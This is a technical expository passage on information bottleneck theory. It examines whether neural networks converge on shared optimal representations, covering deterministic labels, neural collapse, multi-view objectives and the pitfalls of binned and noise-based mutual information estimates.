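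Different encoders can be equally good at the same β, even when the input does not completely determine the target. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby write that in such cases β picks out a single point on the curve, with a specific encoder, and *The Dual Information Bottleneck* contains a similar statement, but Agmon's examples show that this is too strong. In one example, an annotator sees several equally likely species and confuses every pair equally often. If there are three species, and the annotator names the right one 80 per cent of the time and each wrong one 10 per cent of the time, the best encoder keeps no information below β ≈ 2.013. At that value, an encoder that reports the right species 53 per cent of the time, and each wrong one 23.5 per cent, does just as well as one that keeps nothing, and it keeps about 0.12 bits. So does any encoder that uses this code for a random fraction of the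 inputs and sends a blank for the rest. These encoders lie at different points along a straight stretch of the curve, so in this example the amount of information kept identifies the encoder even though β does not. When the input fully determines the label, very different encoders can be optimal even at the same point on the curve.

### Inputs with slightly different predictions

The uniqueness proof for minimal sufficient statistics is less informative when no two inputs have the same label probabilities. Charvin and colleagues point out that if one draws the probabilities p(x,y) at random, the minimal sufficient statistic is almost certainly just a relabelling of X. For example, if the annotator recognizes the two cats 90 and 89 per cent of the time and the two dogs 88 and 87 per cent of the time, all four pictures have different label probabilities, so the minimal sufficient statistic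 is the exact picture. The two single-neuron networks described earlier both identified every picture but placed different pictures next to each other. With these label probabilities, both reach the right-hand end of the curve. The proof guarantees that each is a recoding of the other, but not that both place the cats next to each other.

A defender can reply that inputs don't need exactly the same predictions for the bottleneck to encode them similarly. Suppose the annotator recognizes one cat 89 per cent of the time and the other three pictures 90 per cent of the time. At β = 1.81, the optimal encoder's chances of outputting "cat" for the two cats differ by about half a percentage point. At moderate β, optimal encoders therefore treat inputs with similar predictions almost alike.

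Tavakoli and Bose also prove that if F(X) is not quite sufficient, losing a little information about Y, the best encoder that uses only F(X) can fall short of the true optimum by only a limited amount, whatever the value of β. This limit is loose. Merging the two cats in the last example loses about 0.0001 bits about the label, but the theorem only limits the shortfall in L/β to 0.05 bits. A nearly optimal score also does not imply a representation close to the optimal one. In the original example at β = 1.81, even an encoder that keeps no information about the input has an L only 0.05 above the minimum.

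### Finite samples

The curve is defined by the true distribution p(X,Y), but a network learns from a finite sample, which has its own curve. If the annotator labels each of the four pictures once, there is only a 66 per cent chance that all four labels are right. Otherwise, at least one picture in the sample is grouped with the wrong species. Two networks trained on separately labelled samples could therefore have different optima.

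Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on between 3 and 85 per cent of their 4,096 possible inputs. As the sample grew, each layer's final position moved along a smooth line, and the layers' information about the label came closer to the true curve. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby propose that the layers settle on the finite sample's curve, which one can compute from the same three self-consistent equations. Networks trained on the same examples share that curve, whether or not it is close to the true one.

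The difficulty is more serious for photographs or text. Almost no photograph occurs twice in a training set, so the sample usually contains at most one label for each. To estimate p(y|x) for a photograph, a network must use the labels of similar ones. Which photographs count as similar depends on the network's architecture and training, neither of which is part of the bottleneck objective. The true optimum is still the same for every network, but what each network can learn about it from the sample may differ.

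### What optimal networks have in common

Suppose that two networks have the same input and target variables and lie at the same point on the curve, and that the optimal encoder at that point is unique after the reduction described above. There is then a one-to-one function f between the values of their representations such that

p₂(f(t)|x) = p₁(t|x) for every x and t.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the encoders of the two networks. Both networks confuse the same inputs with the same probabilities, and the matching values t and f(t) predict the same target. If the representations are minimal sufficient statistics, the encoders are deterministic and the second representation is f applied to the first. If the encoders are random, only the probabilities match. For example, if two networks each flip the species label independently 10 per cent of the time, they will agree about a given picture 82 per cent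 of the time.

In the Gaussian case, f is an invertible linear map if both representations are linear in X apart from the noise. In general, f can be any invertible function, including one that changes which inputs are close together.

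## How the prediction target decides what is kept

Networks with the same inputs and target share an optimal representation, but that representation may keep very little information about the input. For example, a network that only has to name the animal in a photograph can discard the animal's posture, the background and the light, while a network that has to predict the next frame of a film needs all three.

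### Labels that the input determines

In many classification datasets each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, worked out which representations optimize the bottleneck objective in this case. They point out that a training set usually has this property even if the true labels are uncertain, because each input occurs only once.

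I(T;Y) can never exceed I(X;T) or the entropy of the label, H(Y). When the input determines the label, the best encoders reach the lower of these two limits, so the information curve consists of two straight lines. One rises from the origin with a slope of 1 to a corner where both coordinates equal H(Y), and the other runs flat to the right. A representation that copies the label lies at this corner, which is at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits on both axes when there are ten equally likely classes.

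The information that T holds about X is the sum of what it holds about the label and what it holds about X beyond the label, I(X;T|Y). The objective can therefore be written as

L = I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y)

For any β above 1, copying the label makes the first term zero and maximizes I(T;Y), so the corner is optimal. Below 1, the best representation is empty, and at exactly 1, all points on the rising line are equally good. The optimal representation therefore jumps from 0 to 3.32 bits as β passes 1, whereas with the annotator who mislabels one picture in ten, it became more detailed gradually as β rose above 1.56.

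This helps the bottleneck explanation in one respect, because two networks with very different values of β would still have the same optimum, where the representation is unique apart from relabelling and irrelevant randomness. But that representation would contain only the label. Every picture of a dog would have the same representation, so the optimum cannot explain why two networks agree on which dogs look alike.

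### Trivial solutions along the curve

Below the corner, the solution is no longer unique. Suppose an encoder outputs the label half the time and a blank otherwise. A blank carries no information about the label, so the encoder keeps half of 3.32 bits, or 1.66 bits, about Y. It also keeps 1.66 bits about X, because its output depends on the input only through the label. It therefore lies on the curve, although it only discards the label at random. Changing how often the encoder outputs a blank gives every point on the rising line.

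| Representation of ten equally likely classes | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Always blank | 0 | 0 |
| The label 30 per cent of the time, otherwise blank | 1 | 1 |
| Which of two groups of five classes | 1 | 1 |
| The label half the time, otherwise blank | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| The label | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| The label and one irrelevant bit about the input | 4.32 | 3.32 |

Ten classes can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. All 126 divisions lie at the same point, but none is a recoding of another. So the premise that networks at the same point have the same representation is false along the rising line, except at its ends.

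Kolchinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. If the classes are equally common, a compressed representation that merges border collies with teapots and golden retrievers with coffeepots gets the same score as the more intuitive one that merges collies with retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. Useful representations can also lie on the information bottleneck curve, but the objective does not score them higher.

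### Layers of an accurate classifier

Kolchinsky and colleagues show that when a network classifies every input correctly, its deeper layers cannot give up information about the target in exchange for more compression, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had expected them to. The last layer determines the correct label, so it holds all H(Y) bits of information about it. Earlier layers hold at least as much, by the data processing inequality, and no layer can hold more. The layers can differ in I(X;T) but not in I(T;Y), so they all lie on the flat line.

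The argument applies to the data on which the network makes no errors, which is often the training set. It does not contradict the trade-off that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, because they had added noise to their labels. It also leaves open whether training compresses, since later layers may still hold less information about X than earlier ones.

The objective also does not determine what a network will keep on the flat line. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error without a penalty on I(X;T), which corresponds to an infinite β. Every representation that identifies the label is then equally good, from a copy of the label alone to a copy of the whole image.

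### The experiment with handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their network passed each image through a layer of two neurons and added noise to the layer's output to keep I(X;T) finite. They trained the network to minimize the prediction error plus an estimate of I(X;T). For each β, they trained it 20 times and kept the best result.

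Kolchinsky and colleagues found only three kinds of solution. Without a compression penalty, the two neurons held about 11.5 bits about the image and nearly all the information about the digit, in ten spread-out clusters. With a penalty, the network reached the corner and formed ten compact clusters. When the penalty was too strong, all the images fell into a single cluster. This collapse occurred at a β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, which they attributed to practical limits of the optimization.

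A modified objective, described below, reached points between the corner and the origin. As the penalty grew, the number of clusters fell from ten to six, three and one. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same settings, including the data, target and penalty, grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to choose the two digits that get their own clusters, and each keeps about 0.92 bits.

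### Labels that the input almost determines

Real labels contain errors, but a few errors change little. Let ε be the total absolute difference between the true joint distribution p(X,Y) and one in which the input fully determines the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that for β above 1, the optimal I(X;T) lies between

H(Y) − γβ/(β−1) and H(Y) + γβ, where γ = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂|Y|.

Here |Y| is the number of classes. If one label in 200 is wrong, ε is 0.01, and with ten classes γ is 0.37 bits. At β = 2, the amount of information in the optimal representation is therefore within 0.73 bits of H(Y), still not much more than the label. Encoders that output blanks at random also come within 0.37 bits of the curve at every point. In a classifier that always gives the most likely label, the layers can differ by at most 0.1 bits in how much information they hold about Y.

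The upper limit rises as β grows. At β = 100 it allows about 37 extra bits, enough to tell apart every image in any existing dataset. If the slight uncertainty about labels varies between images, the optimal representation for a network that weights prediction very heavily could therefore contain much more than the label.

### Modified objectives

Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term and minimizing I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y). On the rising line, I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are equal, so for a representation with r bits the objective is r² − βr, which is lowest at r = β/2. With ten classes, a β of 3.32 gives 1.66 bits, and any β of 6.64 or more gives the corner. Each point on the rising line below the corner now has its own β.

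Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, proved that the square is one choice among many. Any function u that rises at an increasing rate will do, with the objective

u(I(X;T)) − β I(T;Y)

If the shape of the curve is known, one can calculate the β that gives each amount of compression. On the rising line, β is the slope of u at the desired number of bits. When u is a very steep exponential function, a wide range of β gives almost the same compression, so one training run is enough even if the curve is unknown. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues aimed for 2 bits on MNIST and 16 bits on a set of questions in six classes, and came close to both. In their MNIST experiments, the information about the label changed in jumps that matched changes in the number of clusters, but they have no proof that the two are connected.

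These objectives can select a point on the curve, but different representations still tie at that point. The deterministic information bottleneck of Strouse and Schwab removes some of these ties by replacing I(X;T) with the entropy of T. The encoder that outputs a blank half the time is no longer optimal, because it has an entropy of 2.66 bits but holds only 1.66 bits about the label. However, Kolchinsky and colleagues show that every grouping of whole classes still lies on the new curve, including one that puts collies with teapots. Selecting one grouping over another requires an objective with some measure of how similar the classes are.

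Two encoders can also hold the same number of bits about the input when one keeps mostly information about the label and the other keeps mostly details that vary within each class. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate penalty on the within-class details, and reports the clearest gains in classification when training data are scarce. This penalty pushes a network to keep only information about the label, so it does not make the optimal representation richer.

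### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifiers sometimes do approach an arrangement that contains little besides the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets. They continued training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and observed four changes in the last layer before the output:

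- The activations for images of the same class moved towards their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart in angle.
- The weights that the network uses to score each class lined up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision became the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

The resulting class means form a simplex. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C−1). The means point in opposite directions for two classes, are 120 degrees apart for three, and are about 96 degrees apart for ten. Papyan and colleagues define the simplex only up to rotation and scale.

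A fully collapsed layer holds the label and no other information about the input, so it lies at the corner of the information curve. The bottleneck's optimum allows the ten class representations to be anywhere as long as they differ, but collapse places them at the vertices of a simplex, which fixes every distance between them apart from the overall scale. A similarity measure that ignores rotation and scale would therefore count two fully collapsed networks as identical.

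Yet this shared arrangement contains almost no information about what the classes are or how they relate. In a simplex, a cat is exactly as far from a dog as from a truck. A network trained on ten kinds of clothing would have the same arrangement as one trained on ten digits. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats neural collapse as a form of lossy compression that loses too much to preserve the distribution of the data.

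### Where collapse is incomplete

Papyan and colleagues used classes of equal size and stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Both conditions affect the result. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) reports that when classes differ in size, images still gather around their class means, but the angles between the means depend on the class sizes. It also proves that the simplex returns if the training loss is averaged within each class first and then across classes.

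Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared training algorithms in about 3,900 runs. Collapse appeared with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. It did not appear with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately instead of including it in the gradient before adjusting the steps. In one network trained on pictures of clothing, the variation within classes fell by more than 97 per cent with both Adam and AdamW. But a measure based on the sum of the class weights, which must reach zero in a complete collapse, fell by 81 per cent with Adam and grew with AdamW. Two runs with nearly the same training loss could also end with clearly different geometry, so the prediction target alone does not determine the geometry.

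Collapse may also be limited to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not hold on test images, and that stronger collapse in training sometimes accompanied worse performance on test data and new tasks. Galanti and colleagues had found that collapse extends to test images and even to new classes, so the evidence conflicts.

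The most informative result on shared representations is in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023). They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 photographs into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained networks on the merged labels. The networks showed the usual signs of collapse, yet the cluster for each merged label contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes. Yang and colleagues found these smaller clusters without using the original labels, trained a simple classifier on them, and recovered the ten classes with 93 per cent accuracy on test images, about as accurate as a network trained on all ten labels.

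For five equally likely labels, the optimal representation holds 2.32 bits and does not distinguish an airplane from a dog, which share a label. The networks' representations still showed this difference after 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, they formed ten clusters, which only later drew together into five. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two, the networks again went through a stage with ten clusters. Similarities among the inputs evidently shape a representation before the labels do, and some of the information that networks share may be information that the bottleneck would discard.

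Tightly clustered representations can still hold information about the input. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) ties compression in the bottleneck sense to shrinking variation within classes, but the connection is not reliable. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026) measured both in about 500 trained networks with noisy representations. Tighter clusters usually went with more information about the input, though in some settings the relationship reversed. The amount of noise also matters, because small differences can survive in a tight cluster if there is little noise, and noise can hide the details in a loose one.

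### Several tasks at once

When the target has more parts, the optimal representation has to keep more detail. Suppose a network sees ten equally common digits and only has to say whether each is odd or even. The corner is then at 1 bit, and 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 share one representation. If the network also has to say whether the digit is at least 5, there are four groups and the corner moves to 1.97 bits. If it also has to say whether the digit is divisible by 3, the corner moves to 2.92 bits, and the only digits that still share a representation are 2 with 4 and 5 with 7.

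A representation that is sufficient for several tasks must separate any two inputs that at least one task treats differently. Huh and colleagues (2024) use a related idea to argue that training a network on many tasks narrows the set of representations it can learn. In the information bottleneck, adding tasks increases the information that the optimal representation keeps, but only networks trained on the same combination of tasks are certain to share that optimum.

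Dubois and colleagues asked how many bits a representation needs to serve a whole family of tasks (described in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023). The family contains every task whose answer stays the same under certain changes to the input, such as cropping a photograph or altering its colours. These changes sort the inputs into sets whose members are interchangeable for every task in the family. If no loss of accuracy is acceptable, the representation must identify which set an input belongs to, because naming the set is itself one of the tasks, but it can discard everything else. What the best representation keeps therefore depends on which changes someone has declared irrelevant.

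### Predicting the next token

With text, the target is the next token, and the same context can have many plausible continuations. Few contexts share exactly the same probabilities for every token, so the minimal sufficient statistic can hold far more bits than the target. For example, if 16 equally likely inputs give 16 different probabilities for a yes-or-no answer, the statistic needs a different value for each input, which takes 4 bits, although the answer contains at most 1.

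Such a target makes the optimum richer, but networks with different values of β would then have different optima, which was not a problem with fully determined labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a lemma that the curve has no straight stretches if every input gives every label a positive probability, so each β would have its own point on the curve. Agmon's example of three species that an annotator confuses equally often is a counterexample to the lemma, because its curve begins with a straight stretch even though all its probabilities are positive.

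In the training text, most long contexts occur only once, followed by one token, so within that sample the context does determine the target. The corner for the sample would be a copy of the next token, which a model could reach only by memorizing the text. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) describes language models as undertrained in the sense that they don't reach this point, and notes that tokens also differ greatly in frequency. Both facts violate the conditions under which Papyan and colleagues observed collapse. Even so, across hundreds of language models, measures of collapse rose with model size and training, and were associated with better generalization even among models of the same size. A tendency to group contexts by their next token is weaker than full collapse. Conklin and colleagues tried to measure directly how much information language models lose, which is a separate question.

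### Paired views of the same scene

Self-supervised learning trains networks without labels. One common method uses two views of the same thing, X₁ and X₂, such as two crops of a photograph or the pictures and sound of a film. The network learns representations from which one view helps predict the other. Since nobody has specified a task, the method needs an assumption about what will be relevant. Sridharan and Kakade proposed that what matters is the information the views share. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun state this multi-view assumption as

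I(Y;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε and I(Y;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε

where Y is a later task and ε is small. Either view alone is then almost enough for the task, and the other adds at most ε bits.

Federici and colleagues turned the assumption into a bottleneck objective. The representation T₁ of the first view should minimize

I(X₁;T₁|X₂) − β I(X₂;T₁)

The first term is the information in T₁ that only the first view contains, and the second is the information T₁ holds about the other view. Because T₁ depends only on X₁, the objective equals I(X₁;T₁) − (β+1) I(X₂;T₁). This is the original bottleneck objective with the second view as the target and a weight of β+1 instead of β on prediction.

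Suppose each picture shows a cat or a dog, standing or lying, by day or by night, with all eight combinations equally likely. If the second picture in a pair shows the same species in the same posture at a random time, the two pictures share 2 bits. The optimal representation keeps the species and the posture and discards the time of day. If the posture also varies at random, the optimal representation keeps only the species, as it would if the target were a species label. Two identical pictures share all 3 bits, so nothing can be discarded. The choice of pairs therefore determines what is kept, as the choice of labels does in a classifier.

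Different representations can also tie again. If the views share 2 bits, species and posture, one representation might hold only the species and another only the posture. Both keep 1 bit about each view and lie on the curve, although they have no information in common. A richer target moves the corner further out, but the line leading to it stays straight as long as the shared features can be read exactly from either view.

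The assumption fails when a task needs something that only one view contains. In the example, the time of day in one picture cannot be predicted from the other, so training on such pairs does not reward a network for keeping it. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun give the case of a film and its soundtrack, which may share enough information to recognize an object but not to track its movement. Wang and colleagues showed that the minimal representation can then do worse on the task than one that keeps more. They propose rewarding information about the input, which the bottleneck penalizes. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun expect the assumption to become less useful as a single model serves more tasks, because it is harder to find information that none of them will need.

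## What it means for a layer to lose information about its input

The second premise is that training brings a network's layers to the bottleneck optimum. A layer usually has to discard information about its input to get there, so researchers have looked for compression during training. But they use "compression" to mean two different things, which Geiger (2020) distinguishes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*. Information loss is a fall in I(X;T), which means the activations carry less information about which input produced them. Geometric compression is when the activations shrink towards a point or gather into clusters, which can happen without information loss.

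Consider again a layer with one neuron that receives two cat pictures and two dog pictures, all equally likely. Suppose training moves the cats' activations from 1 and 2 to 1 and 1.001, and the dogs' from 9 and 10 to 9 and 9.001. The activations now form two tight clusters, but each picture still has its own value, so I(X;T) remains 2 bits.

### Why the exact value stays the same

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. A layer in such a network can lose information only by giving different inputs exactly the same activations. This is rare with common activation functions, which neurons apply to the weighted sum of their inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Because tanh is strictly increasing, different sums always give different activations, even if those activations are very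 close.

If the input is continuous, I(X;T) is infinite. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, and rescaling it to a smaller range loses none of the information in them. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy restate a theorem by Amjad and Geiger that, for tanh and similar activation functions, I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost all weights, even if the layer has fewer neurons than the input has components. "Almost all" means that weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

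If the input comes from a finite dataset and no two inputs produce the same activations in a layer, that layer identifies the input exactly, so the exact I(X;T) is finite but constant, equal to H(X) whatever the weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task has 4,096 equally likely inputs, so H(X) is 12 bits. I(T;Y) likewise stays at its maximum, I(X;Y), so every layer is at the same point in the information plane before, during and after training. The label in this task depends only on which of 64 groups the input belongs to, so a minimal sufficient statistic holds at most 6 bits. Every layer therefore always holds at least 6 bits more than a minimal sufficient statistic would.

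Language models behave the same way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, different prompts give different activations at the last token, from which a model predicts the next one. This holds both at random initialization and after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. For the smooth components in these models, that distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations, and showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into the zero-volume set.

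They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no two with the same activations. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no matches either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. So in the strict sense, the last-token representation still contains the whole prompt.

### How bins and noise give changing numbers

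Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby nevertheless reported values of I(X;T) that rose and fell. They divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only the bin containing each activation. Two inputs then count as the same if their activations share a bin in every neuron. The binned representation is a function of X, so its mutual information with X equals its entropy, which one can compute by counting the inputs in each combination of bins.

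Another method is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the activations, for the calculation only. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, used a kernel estimate of this kind, which gives an upper bound on the information that remains after adding the noise:

I(X;T) ≈ −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

Here tᵢ is the list of activations for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The expression in square brackets is roughly the share of inputs whose activations lie within about σ of those of input i. If all the inputs are far apart, that share is 1/n and the estimate is log₂ n. If they form k tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, the share is 1/k and the estimate is log₂ k. If all the activations coincide, the estimate is zero. The estimate depends only on the distances between activations, measured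 in units of σ.

With four pictures, bins whose edges are at whole numbers and noise with σ = 1, the two methods give these values in bits:

| Activations (cats; dogs) | Exact I(X;T) | Binned I(X;T) | Kernel estimate of I(X;T) | Binned I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2; 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1, 1.001; 9, 9.001 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0.1; 0.45, 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

In the second row, the activations have clustered by species, and the binned estimate has dropped by exactly the bit that is not needed to predict the label. In the third row, the activations are those of the first row divided by 20. By this estimate, all the information has been lost, including the species, although a later neuron could undo the change by multiplying by 20.

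The width of the bins matters just as much. Bins narrower than 0.001 would restore the second row to 2 bits, and a single bin from 0 to 20 would give zero in every row. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues recomputed the values for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network with several bin widths. The curves differed widely, and with very narrow bins they approached the constant 12 bits. As Geiger explains, *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets the bin edges at percentiles of each layer's current activations, so the bins change during training. If all the activations shrink by the same factor, the bins shrink too and the estimate stays the same, whereas with fixed bins the shrinkage would look like compression.

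These estimates can also violate the data processing inequality. If the activations in the third row pass to a neuron that multiplies them by 20, the binned estimate rises from 0 to 2 bits between the layers. The inequality still holds for the activations themselves, but the binned estimate can rise because the next layer receives the original activations, not their binned versions. The estimates also depend on the number of neurons, because a narrow layer has fewer possible combinations of bins. Geiger suggests this may be why the estimates fell with depth in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, whose hidden layers narrow from ten neurons to three.

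### One neuron with a growing weight

Saxe and colleagues used a very small model to show how binning alone can produce apparent compression. The input X is a standard Gaussian variable. A single neuron multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh, and 30 equal bins divide the range from −1 to 1. The probability of each bin is the probability that X falls between two limits, so the binned information can be calculated exactly. They repeated the calculation for a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. With bins 1/15 wide for both neurons, the values in bits are:

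| Weight w | tanh neuron | ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At a weight of 0.01, every tanh activation is close to zero and falls into one of the two middle bins, so the bin depends only on the sign of X. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins, and at a weight of 1 the estimate is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Beyond that, more inputs saturate the neuron, pushing its output close to −1 or 1. Eventually nearly all the activations fall into the two outermost bins, and the estimate drops back towards 1 bit. The ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. Half of its inputs always give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

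Yet the tanh neuron loses no information at any of these weights, because X can always be recovered from its exact activation. The ReLU neuron does lose information, because it maps the negative half of its inputs to zero. Its exact mutual information with X is still infinite, because every positive input can be recovered exactly. The estimate shows compression in the tanh neuron but not in the ReLU neuron, even though only the ReLU neuron loses information.

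Networks usually start with small weights, and a tanh network has to increase them to compute much more than a linear function. Saxe and colleagues therefore expected binned estimates for tanh networks to rise and then fall during training, and they found this pattern in trained networks too. The fall depends on where the bins are. When they spaced the bins evenly along the neuron's input instead of its output, which makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1, the estimate for the single tanh neuron kept rising with the weight.

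### The loss of a common currency

Mutual information seemed suited to comparing networks because invertible recoding does not change it. Saxe and colleagues object that once an analyst adds bins or noise, different architectures no longer share this "common currency". Their example is a linear network with one hidden neuron, whose activation is w₁X and whose output is w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by a number c and multiplying w₂ by c leaves the output unchanged for every input. If X is a standard Gaussian variable and the analyst adds noise with standard deviation σ to the hidden neuron, the measured information is

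I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²))

With w₁ and σ both equal to 1, this gives 0.5 bits for c = 1, 0.007 bits for c = 10 and 3.3 bits for c = 0.1. All three networks compute the same function, so they make the same errors on new data. The same rescaling works in ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

This weakens the third premise, that different networks reach the same point in the information plane. By the exact measure, deterministic networks trained on the same finite dataset all share a point as long as they give every input its own activations. They share it even before training, so we can't infer anything about what they have learned from the agreement. By an estimated measure, two networks may share a point because their representations are similar or because their activations have a similar scale relative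 to the bins. Two networks whose representations differ only in scale may also land at different points.

Comparisons between studies have the same problem. Geiger argues that information planes from different estimators are not directly comparable, even though their axes have the same labels, so two studies need not conflict if one finds compression and the other doesn't. An extra assumption is still needed, because finite values in an information plane generally depend on a choice such as binning or added noise, according to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026).

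Comparing a binned layer with the information curve is still legitimate. The binned activations are a random variable computed from X, so they count as an encoder and cannot lie above the curve. But a position close to the curve shows only that the binned representation is nearly optimal, whereas the network passes the unbinned activations to its next layer.

### Finite precision

Rounding in real computers can cause information loss, but it explains very little of the loss that 30 bins seem to show. A standard 32-bit number has about 2³² possible values, so every computed activation already falls into a bin, which is one defence of the estimates. When Saxe and colleagues repeated their measurements at this precision, information in most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. It fell only in the smallest, last layers of the tanh network near the end of training, when saturation became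 strong enough for the computer to round different activations to the same number.

The defence works better for networks with very coarse activations. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) used layers in which each neuron outputs only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, so it can hold at most 10 bits, and a fall in I(X;T) is a real loss of information about the input. They often observed such a fall in their trained networks.

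Even here, too few samples can make the entropy estimate too low. If each of N sampled inputs produces its own pattern, the estimate is log₂ N, even if the true entropy over all possible inputs is much higher. In a test with 1,000 samples of random binary patterns, the estimate began to fall short of the true entropy at about seven or eight neurons and levelled off near 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger conclude that 10,000 images are enough for layers of about ten binary neurons. They criticize earlier measurements on networks with 8-bit activations because a layer of eight such neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and a reliable estimate could take some 10³⁵ samples.

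### Noise inside the network

Noise can also be part of the network instead of the analysis. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron during both training and use. I(X;T) is then finite and depends on the weights, and the data processing inequality holds because each layer receives the noisy output of the one before.

To check that such networks resemble ordinary ones, they trained both kinds on handwritten digits. The ordinary network made 50 errors on average on the 10,000 validation images. Networks with noise levels of 0.05 and 0.1 made 50 and 51, but those with a noise level of 0.5 made 2,200. At low noise, the hidden representations were also similar to those of the ordinary network. This supports using noisy networks as a model of ordinary ones, although it does not make I(X;T) finite in the ordinary network.

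Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate the cause of compression with a single noisy tanh neuron. Its inputs are −3, −1 and 1 from one class and 3 from the other. At first the weight is zero, so all four activations are the same and the neuron holds no information about its input. As the weight grows, the activations move apart and the information rises towards 2 bits, the amount needed to tell four inputs apart. Later the activations for the three inputs of the same class all approach −1, where the noise hides the differences between them. About 1.5 bits remain when two of them have merged, and about 0.8 bits when all three have.

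The noise level still determines the result. If it is high, the three inputs of the same class are never distinguishable, and the information only rises as the two classes separate. In a noisy network, this reflects what the next layer can recover, but in a deterministic network it results from the analyst's choice of σ. Exact measurement also requires many samples. For Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's small network, a theoretical guarantee that the error was within about a tenth of the plotted range would have required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that more did not change the results. The number required grows exponentially with the number of neurons, which rules out this method for wide layers.

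### Clustering as the quantity of interest

The most far-reaching defence is that the estimates measure clustering rather than information loss. Goldfeld and colleagues call clustering "the fundamental phenomenon of interest". Binned entropy falls as activations cluster, because they occupy fewer bins. In the group's noisy networks, it rose and fell with the exact mutual information, although the values differed. On this view, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed real clustering in their network but mislabelled it as information loss.

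Geiger is more cautious about which geometric change the estimates detect. With fixed bins, a fall in the estimate may mean that the activations have clustered or that they have all shrunk, and researchers need to look at the activations or adjust the scale to tell which. But he defends the information plane as a two-number summary of a layer's geometry at each stage of training, provided that researchers take the estimator into account.

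Binning also detects clusters poorly in wide layers. When Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in their digit classifier, nearly every one of the 10,000 images still had its own combination of bins in every layer. Yet the distances between activations showed that images of the same digit had moved closer together relative to images of different digits. The binned entropy did not reveal this clustering because the number of possible combinations doubles with each added neuron.

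### What would support the second premise

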